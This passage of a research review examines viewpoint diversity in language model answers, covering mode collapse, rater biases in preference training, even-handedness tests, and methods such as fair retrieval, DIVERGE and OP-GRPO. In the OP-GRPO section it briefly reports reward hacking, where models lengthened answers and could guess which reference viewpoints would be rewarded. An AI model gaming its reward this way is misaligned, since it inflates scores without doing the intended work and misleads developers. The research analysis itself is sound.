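They also point out that nobody collected human answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that keeps using it might be reproducing human habits faithfully. Still, the river appeared in 80.5% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the original data they re-examined.

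In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) count distinct valid answers instead of using similarity scores. They asked ten models to write about a well-known member of one of six professions, using 36 prompts and 100 samples of each. Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles about a physicist. Together, the models named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. Those lists include many obscure names, so full coverage isn't a sensible goal, but ten samples from one model contained only 1.9 to 4 different valid names on average. In mathematics, the models also often gave the same proof of a theorem that has many.

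The study's most useful idea is to separate what a model offers by default from what it can produce. To estimate what a model can produce, the researchers repeated each prompt 100 times and listed the people already named so that the model had to choose someone else. Gemini 3 then produced 88 names on average, about 30 times as many as it had offered by default. That fits the reward formula, which lowers the probability of an answer without deleting the knowledge behind it. But the study didn't include models from before preference training, so it can't show that the training caused the gap.

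The same test would work for viewpoints. If a model mentions disabled access only after an evaluator has ruled out clean air, public space, shops and buses, it can produce V4 but doesn't do so by default. Wright and colleagues found that newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, so the trend is not simply towards more repetition.

### Coverage within one answer

Very few studies compare the viewpoints in a single answer before and after training. The most direct is *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, in which Lake, Choi and Durrett gave 434 controversial questions to the smallest Llama 2 model and to its chat version, which was trained for helpfulness. They sampled five answers per question and had GPT-4 label each answer's stance.

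The untrained model mostly took one side, while the chat version mostly gave both. The chat version's five answers to a question also agreed with one another more often, and the overlap in vocabulary between samples rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Training made the model less diverse across samples but more diverse within each answer, as in the toy case where raters give the multi-view answer a score of 1.3.

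Lake, Choi and Durrett also looked for useful material that the training had removed. On open-ended questions, mostly from online forums, they had GPT-4 check whether an answer from the untrained model contained anything missing from the chat version's answer. Answers that did were usually unhelpful, and they conclude that the chat model loses little of value. That may well be right for most questions, but GPT-4 has also had preference training and might rate an unusual viewpoint as unhelpful for the same reason that the chat model left it out.

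The chat version's answers to the controversial questions were also about eleven times as long (an average of 412 words or tokens, compared with 37). Part of the gain in coverage therefore comes from writing more, and someone who reads only the first 67 words might not benefit. Some of the change may also be possible without rewards. When the researchers put three sample answers in the untrained model's prompt, its answers became longer and more consistent without further training.

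An answer labeled "both" can also omit V4, and consistency makes that omission worse. If an untrained model mentions disabled access in one answer out of ten, a few readers will see it, but if a trained model gives everyone the same overview, all of them may miss it.

This result comes from one small model from 2023, so it shows that helpfulness training can widen the range of viewpoints in an answer, but not that it usually does. A newer study would need to compare answers of the same length to the same questions before and after each stage of training, and score them against a reference set of viewpoints.

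### What raters reward

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF may steer models towards Overton pluralism to the extent that users prefer it, and they call for more research. There is still little direct evidence on whether raters reward balance. Research on ratings in general suggests that raters have some habits that would raise the score of an answer presenting several views and others that would lower it.

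Longer answers probably include more viewpoints because they have more room for them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known tendencies of language models that act as judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. However, a judge with this preference would also reward padding.

Familiarity probably hurts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* cites research by Zhang and others in which human annotators favoured answers that an untrained model already considered likely, even when the alternatives were equally correct. We can add this to the earlier formula. If the reward is an answer's quality plus α · ln *p*₀(*y*), the result of training becomes:

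*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/τ) · exp(quality/τ)

When α equals τ, the starting probability is squared. If a one-sided answer starts at 45% and an equally good multi-view answer starts at 5%, training increases the ratio between them from 9:1 to 81:1. A reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would still produce this result, because the ratings themselves reflect a preference for familiar answers.

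*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the known biases in preference data. This bias could favour either balanced or one-sided answers, depending on who the raters are. Suppose each rater gives 1 to an answer that supports their own side, 0 to one that opposes it, and 0.7 to a balanced one. If 60% of raters want to close a city centre to cars, the answer supporting closure averages 0.6, the opposing one 0.4 and the balanced one 0.7, so the balanced answer scores highest. If 80% want to close it, the answer supporting closure averages 0.8 and scores highest. A politically mixed group of raters can therefore reward balance even if every rater prefers answers that support their own side.

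Early projects did not deliberately recruit such a group. Korbak and colleagues note that most hired raters only in the United States or in both the United States and Southeast Asia. In two of those projects, raters agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

Raters also take shortcuts. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters judging an answer with both strengths and weaknesses tend to rely on whichever aspect stands out, and under time pressure they may go by superficial features. *compar:IA* adds that the opening of an answer can have an outsized effect on the vote. If a balanced answer opened with the case against closing the centre, hurried raters who support closure might vote against it before reaching the arguments for their side.

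*Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that HelpSteer2, a widely used set of ratings for training, excludes samples on which raters strongly disagreed. Much of the disagreement the study found was about style, personal taste and refusals, so removing it is partly sensible. But contested political questions probably produce disagreement too, and a reward model trained on few of them has little basis for scoring answers to them.

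Jiang and colleagues tested how well reward models do on such cases. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that the models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely when raters disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Some weakening is expected, since a correlation is harder to detect when the ratings barely differ. But such errors are harmful in training. With τ at 0.1, scoring one of two equally good answers 0.1 too high multiplies its frequency relative to the other by 2.7.

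### Even-handedness as a goal of training

Developers can aim for balance directly instead of leaving it to the raters' habits. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar mention that OpenAI and Meta have put more emphasis on balanced responses. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political even-handedness. OpenAI's test uses neutral and slanted questions about political topics, and one of the faults it checks for is covering one side of an issue more fully than the other. Anthropic's test compares the quality of a model's responses to paired requests from opposing political sides, and separately scores whether each response acknowledges opposing views. Anthropic has also said that it uses reinforcement learning to reward even-handed behaviour in its Claude models.

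In the toy case, a developer who rewards balance directly raises the multi-view answer's score from 0.7 towards 1.3. Diversity across samples can therefore be low even when the developer is deliberately trying to present more views. Fu and colleagues go further by training a small model to give several perspectives without being asked.

Even-handedness between two sides is still different from coverage. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of closing the centre to cars and another asks for an essay against it. A model that wrote two equally good one-sided essays would treat the users alike and pass a test that only compared the pair. The score for acknowledging opposing views would reflect the one-sidedness, but a single sentence about lost trade might be enough to earn a good score. Tests built around two political sides also have no obvious place for V5, and they wouldn't detect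 it if both essays left out disabled residents.

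## Raising viewpoint coverage and what it costs

A developer who wants the answer about car-free centres to include V4, the argument about disabled access, can change the pages the model receives, its instructions, or its training. All three can add viewpoints, but the evidence on their drawbacks is uneven.

### Changing what the model retrieves

Retrieval is a natural place to start raising coverage, because even the best retriever on the BERDS benchmark missed a perspective on about 60% of questions. In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) tested whether giving items fairer exposure makes the output worse. Ordinary RAG passes the model the same top few items every time. They instead drew 100 random orderings per query, with higher-scoring items more likely to come first and a setting that controlled how random the orderings were, and gave the model the top five items from each.

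One study combined three retrievers with four language models on tasks that draw on a user's history. On a task using news articles, rankings that were slightly randomised for fairness did at least as well as the fixed one for all twelve combinations, though only two of the gains were statistically significant. Nearly random rankings did significantly worse for all twelve. Randomising for fairness would probably reduce performance more in web search, because 31% of the items in the news task were useful to the model, a much higher share than in a typical web search.

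In the car example, suppose the model reads five of the ten pages. With the fixed ranking it gets V1, V2 and V3, a coverage of 0.6. Five pages chosen at random would give an average coverage of 0.71, and V4's page would be among them half the time, so perhaps only half the readers would get an answer that mentions disabled access. Choosing one page per viewpoint would give every reader full coverage, but it requires knowing which viewpoint each page expresses.

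A retrieved page also has to influence the generated answer. Kim and Diaz counted an item as used if it entailed the model's output. Fairer rankings generally led to more even use of items over many runs. But as the rankings became more random, the model used fewer of its five items, presumably because more of the items were unhelpful. This test suits short outputs, but no single page would entail an answer with five viewpoints, so an evaluator would have to test each statement separately.

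Re-ranking retrieved pages for variety seems to add little variety to the generated text. When Hu and colleagues tried it, the share of distinct claims in ten answers to the same question rose only from 0.465 to 0.475 for GPT-5.1 on a set of general requests, and from 0.403 to 0.429 on political topics. In six of eight combinations of model and question set, ordinary RAG produced less varied claims than the same model without retrieval. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval increased diversity, but they used 200 different prompts per topic, whereas Hu and colleagues repeated each question, which presumably retrieves much the same pages each time.

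More pages about a neglected group don't guarantee better text about it. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, had two small models write encyclopedia articles and titles with and without retrieved examples. Retrieval raised the average overlap with the real text, but it often helped some groups of subjects more than others. When Gemma 2 9B wrote geography articles, the gap between the best-served and worst-served popularity groups grew from 8.3 points to between 16.8 and 20.8, depending on the retriever. But when the same model wrote geography titles, retrieval narrowed the gap in ten of twelve comparisons. Groups with a larger share of the retrieved pages sometimes had higher accuracy and sometimes lower. These groups are kinds of subject, such as popular and little-known places, so the study offers only indirect evidence about viewpoints.

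Another approach is to label opinions before the search. Agrawal and colleagues had a language model record what each opinion in a document was about, how positive and strong it was, and who held it. They then stored each opinion separately with its labels. On forums for online sellers and on hotel reviews, the sentiment of the retrieved documents moved 18% to 48% closer to that of the whole collection. Five annotators compared 48 pairs of answers about the forums and preferred the new system's answers 79.2% of the time.

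The labels also made the search more relevant, which could explain some of the preference. The share of retrieved forum documents that mentioned the topic rose from 24.8% to 35.4%. The range of sentiment widened, but the share of seller size groups represented fell from 78.3% to 68.1%. Sentiment is also a poor substitute for viewpoint. V3 (shops and deliveries) and V4 are both negative about closing the centre, so a set of pages could have the right balance of sentiment without including V4.

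### Asking for several views

The easiest change is to ask for more views in the prompt. Fu and colleagues tried this with four small open models and scored, from 0 to 100, how strongly each answer entailed the reference viewpoints. Asking for several perspectives raised the average score by 4 to 11 points.

These gains probably understate what prompting can do. The prompt specified "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", but the reference set consisted of values, rights and duties. A model that followed the instruction closely would fill much of its answer with things the test didn't count. The wording of a request for diversity can affect which viewpoints the model includes. For the car question, "consider everyone the policy would affect" seems more likely to produce V4 than "give the economic and historical perspectives".

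*Modular Pluralism* reports that asking a model for diverse values did not reliably improve coverage and often led to a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. The paper instead proposes a system that uses six copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on news and social media from the left, centre and right. Each copy comments on the user's question, and a larger model combines the comments into one response.

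This increased coverage of the reference values by 68.5% on average, but coverage had been low to begin with. With the six models, the system covered 15% of the values when Llama 2 13B generated the response and 29% when ChatGPT did. Adding models trained on texts about the cultures of different continents raised these figures to 25% and 38%. A developer who finds that a group is missing can therefore add a model for it without retraining the main one, if there is enough text by or about that group.

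In the last step, though, only 51.2% of the small models' comments were reflected anywhere in the final response, according to an entailment test. If a model trained on the writing of disabled residents contributed V4, readers might have no better than an even chance of seeing it. The main model also added its own material, and 33.8% of the sentences in the final responses had no support in any comment. Some of those sentences may have filled gaps, but nobody checked how many were useful.

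Running six extra models for every question also takes more computing power, and a stronger single model may make them unnecessary. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt the system with a newer model, Qwen3 14B, as the writer, it scored 39.2 on their test. GPT-5.4 alone got the same score when asked for several perspectives.

### Searching for one viewpoint at a time

DIVERGE, the system built by Hu and colleagues, looks for missing viewpoints in rounds:

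1. The model answers the question with ordinary RAG and summarises the viewpoints in its answer.
2. It proposes a viewpoint that it has not yet covered and writes a search query for it.
3. A version of MMR re-ranks the results, penalising pages that resemble those from earlier rounds as well as those already chosen in this one.
4. The model writes a new answer from that viewpoint and revises it to make sure it still addresses the question.

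The last three steps repeat until there are ten answers. The table compares them with ten answers from other methods. An LLM judge scored quality from 1 to 5, and the cost is an average over two GPT-5 models.

| Method | GPT-5 mini, general requests: distinct claims | Quality | GPT-5.1, political topics: distinct claims | Quality | Cost of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate runs | 0.510 | 4.58 | 0.427 | 4.92 | $0.120 |
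| One request for a list of ten | 0.839 | 3.42 | 0.761 | 4.62 | $0.010 |
| Verbalised sampling | 0.822 | 3.60 | 0.773 | 4.80 | $0.012 |
| Ordinary RAG | 0.467 | 4.44 | 0.403 | 4.75 | $0.074 |
| DIVERGE | 0.818 | 4.34 | 0.751 | 4.85 | $0.175 |

Hu and colleagues report that DIVERGE roughly doubles diversity compared with separate runs, while quality falls by less than 2% on average. Quality fell by 3% to 5% on general requests with all four models they tested, but on political topics it fell by at most 1.5%, and with one model it rose by 3.8%. The loss of quality therefore seems negligible for contested questions, at least according to the judge.

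DIVERGE's advantage over simpler methods depends on the model. Verbalised sampling asks for several candidate answers in one prompt, each with an estimated probability, which encourages the model to include less typical ones. With GPT-5 mini, verbalised sampling lowered quality considerably. But with GPT-5.1 on political topics, it produced slightly more distinct claims than DIVERGE and scored almost as well on quality, at about a fifteenth of the average cost. It took 38 seconds, while DIVERGE took 31 minutes, mostly because of web searches.

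The single-prompt methods may lose some quality because their answers are so short. Judging by output cost, ten answers in a list contained about a twelfth as much text as ten separate answers, which leaves little room for the evidence the judge was told to look for.

### Why variety between answers may not help a reader

DIVERGE, verbalised sampling and randomised rankings mainly increase diversity across samples. So do higher temperature settings, which make a model's choice of words more random, and training methods such as DivPO, which reward less common answers. None of these methods necessarily makes a single answer cover more viewpoints. If DIVERGE produced five answers to the car question, each arguing for a different viewpoint, the set would have a coverage of 1.0 but each answer only 0.2.

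The coverage readers get depends on how the candidates are used. Showing all five would give readers full coverage, while showing only the best would give them a single viewpoint. A developer could also have the model merge the five into one text, but the results for *Modular Pluralism* suggest that merging can lose about half the material. Hu and colleagues did not test a merged version, so their results don't show how much DIVERGE would improve the coverage of a single answer.

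### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

Fu and colleagues train for coverage within one answer directly. Their method, OP-GRPO, adapts the reinforcement learning method GRPO to Overton pluralism and has four steps:

1. The model learns from 16,000 examples to list its perspectives and then summarise them in ordinary prose.
2. It writes a group of answers to each training question.
3. A small similarity model matches the listed perspectives to the reference viewpoints, using the one-to-one matching described earlier, and each answer receives a reward.
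4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is the sum of three parts:

| Part | What it rewards | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the reference viewpoints that the list matches | 1.5 |
| Uniqueness | Share of the listed perspectives that are distinct | 0.3 |
| Format | Correct layout, and names from the list that reappear in the summary | 0.2 |

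Suppose four answers to the car question cover four, three, two and one of the five viewpoints, and all get full marks for uniqueness and format. Their rewards are 2.0, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.1. GRPO subtracts the group's average (1.55) from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation (0.34), which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The model then shifts towards the first two answers, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point.

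The first answer already gets the maximum reward, although it omits V4. The coverage reward rises in steps and reaches its maximum when an answer matches 80% of the reference viewpoints, so when there are five viewpoints, including the fifth adds no reward. If the same viewpoint is usually the hardest to produce, the model could learn to omit it every time. Giving some credit for the last 20% would fix this.

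#### What each part contributes

When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B without one-to-one matching, the score on questions with five reference viewpoints fell from 54.6 to 39.4. A reward that counts the same viewpoint twice weakens the incentive to find another one.

The uniqueness reward mostly limits answer length. Removing it lowered the score only from 54.6 to 53.9, but after about 20 training steps the answers kept getting longer. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage made the listed perspectives slightly more distinct but cut the score to 43.7.

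#### Results on the original test

The table shows average scores on questions with 5 to more than 10 reference viewpoints.

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked for several views | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 39.2 | – |

A score of 46.7 means the average estimated probability of entailment was 46.7%, which isn't the same as covering 46.7% of the viewpoints. All four trained models beat GPT-5.4, which is surely far larger.

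The comparison with the plain prompt is not quite fair, because that prompt required a single paragraph, while the trained models were asked for "a structured comprehensive analysis and your opinions". Qwen2.5 3B wrote 162 tokens on average with the plain prompt. After training, its summaries alone averaged 327, so some of the gain from 16.6 to 46.7 must come from the extra length.

The reward also closely resembles the test. The test questions are new to the model and a different program does the scoring, but the reference viewpoints come from the same data set as those used in training. A language model wrote these viewpoints and people reviewed them. The trained model could therefore score well partly by learning which values, rights and duties the reference lists tend to contain. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups.

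#### Results on opinions written by people

OvertonBench is a better check because its reference opinions come from survey participants. Fu and colleagues used it with their changed judge prompt, which tells the judge to look for a matching perspective anywhere in the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.326 when asked for several views. Training raised this to 0.359, a relative gain of 10%, compared with 72% on the original test. Qwen3 8B improved more, from 0.337 to 0.428. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.441, although other models had beaten it on the original test.

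OP-GRPO therefore probably teaches small models to present more views, but most of its advantage on the original test seems specific to that kind of reference set. Nobody has tried it on a model as capable as GPT-5.4, so it's unclear whether it would improve much on a good prompt there.

### Length and unsupported views

Covering more viewpoints in an answer of fixed length leaves fewer words for each. The median Google AI summary in Pew's data was 67 words long. Five viewpoints would get about 13 words each at that length, which is enough to state a reason but not to give evidence for it. A longer answer has room for the evidence, but only people who keep reading will see it.

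A reward for coverage can also encourage a model to add views that few people hold. OP-GRPO has no penalty for low validity, so a model can raise its reward by guessing which viewpoints are in the reference set. In one published example, about playing video games when there is no work to do, the trained model lists ten perspectives, including a right to privacy. The question has only five reference viewpoints, and each can match only one perspective, so validity is at most 0.5. Several of the unmatched perspectives are reasonable, but the reward does not favor them over invented ones.

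Searching the web for evidence helps only partly. When Hu and colleagues removed web search from DIVERGE, quality fell noticeably. But someone on the web defends almost any position, so a supporting page doesn't show that a viewpoint belongs in the answer. *Modular Pluralism* raises a related risk, that someone could deliberately train one of the small models on hateful content and add it to the system. A developer could reduce both risks by including validity in the reward and having people review the unmatched viewpoints.

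### Whether wider answers are less helpful

Hu and colleagues found that every measure of diversity correlated negatively with quality across the methods they tested. Of the 30 low-quality DIVERGE answers they examined, 40% partly drifted from what the user wanted, 30% gave recommendations that were too generic, and 17% dwelt on side issues. This is the most direct evidence that looking for new viewpoints can weaken advice. However, the researchers chose these answers for their low quality, so the percentages don't show how often DIVERGE has such problems or whether ordinary answers have fewer.

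Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that ratings rose after training. They had GPT-5.4 rate answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 4.54 after training, compared with 4.14 when it was only asked for several views, and the other three models they trained improved too. The published scores combine all five qualities, so a gain in depth could hide a loss of clarity.

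The rating prompt also included a question about how well each response worked as an "analysis" of a situation, a task for which several perspectives are almost always welcome. Someone deciding how to vote on closing the city centre might want several perspectives, but someone asking for the easiest way to reach a clinic there probably wants a route. In the video game example, the summary goes through ten perspectives without reaching a conclusion, which is fine for an analysis but doesn't help a person who asked what to do. Neither study had people use the answers to make a decision, so whether answers that cover more viewpoints make worse advice is still mostly a matter of assumption.

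These studies also don't test for false balance, which is presenting a settled question as a debate. Their questions are mostly open-ended or concern values, so a model could do well on them and still have this problem. The risk is probably greatest for OP-GRPO, because it trains models to offer several perspectives without being asked. Hu and colleagues warn that looking for diverse information on medical or financial questions may expose people to inaccurate claims, and recommend extra checks in those areas.

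An evaluator could measure both risks by adding control questions. A test with 100 contested questions could also include 100 with settled answers, such as whether vaccines cause autism, and 100 practical ones, such as how to get to the clinic. The contested questions would show the gain in coverage. People would count how many answers to the settled questions present a false claim as reasonable, and they would check whether answers to the practical questions give usable advice and how long it takes to find. If coverage rose on the contested questions and nothing got worse on the others, the developer would have good evidence that the model had learned when a question calls for several views.
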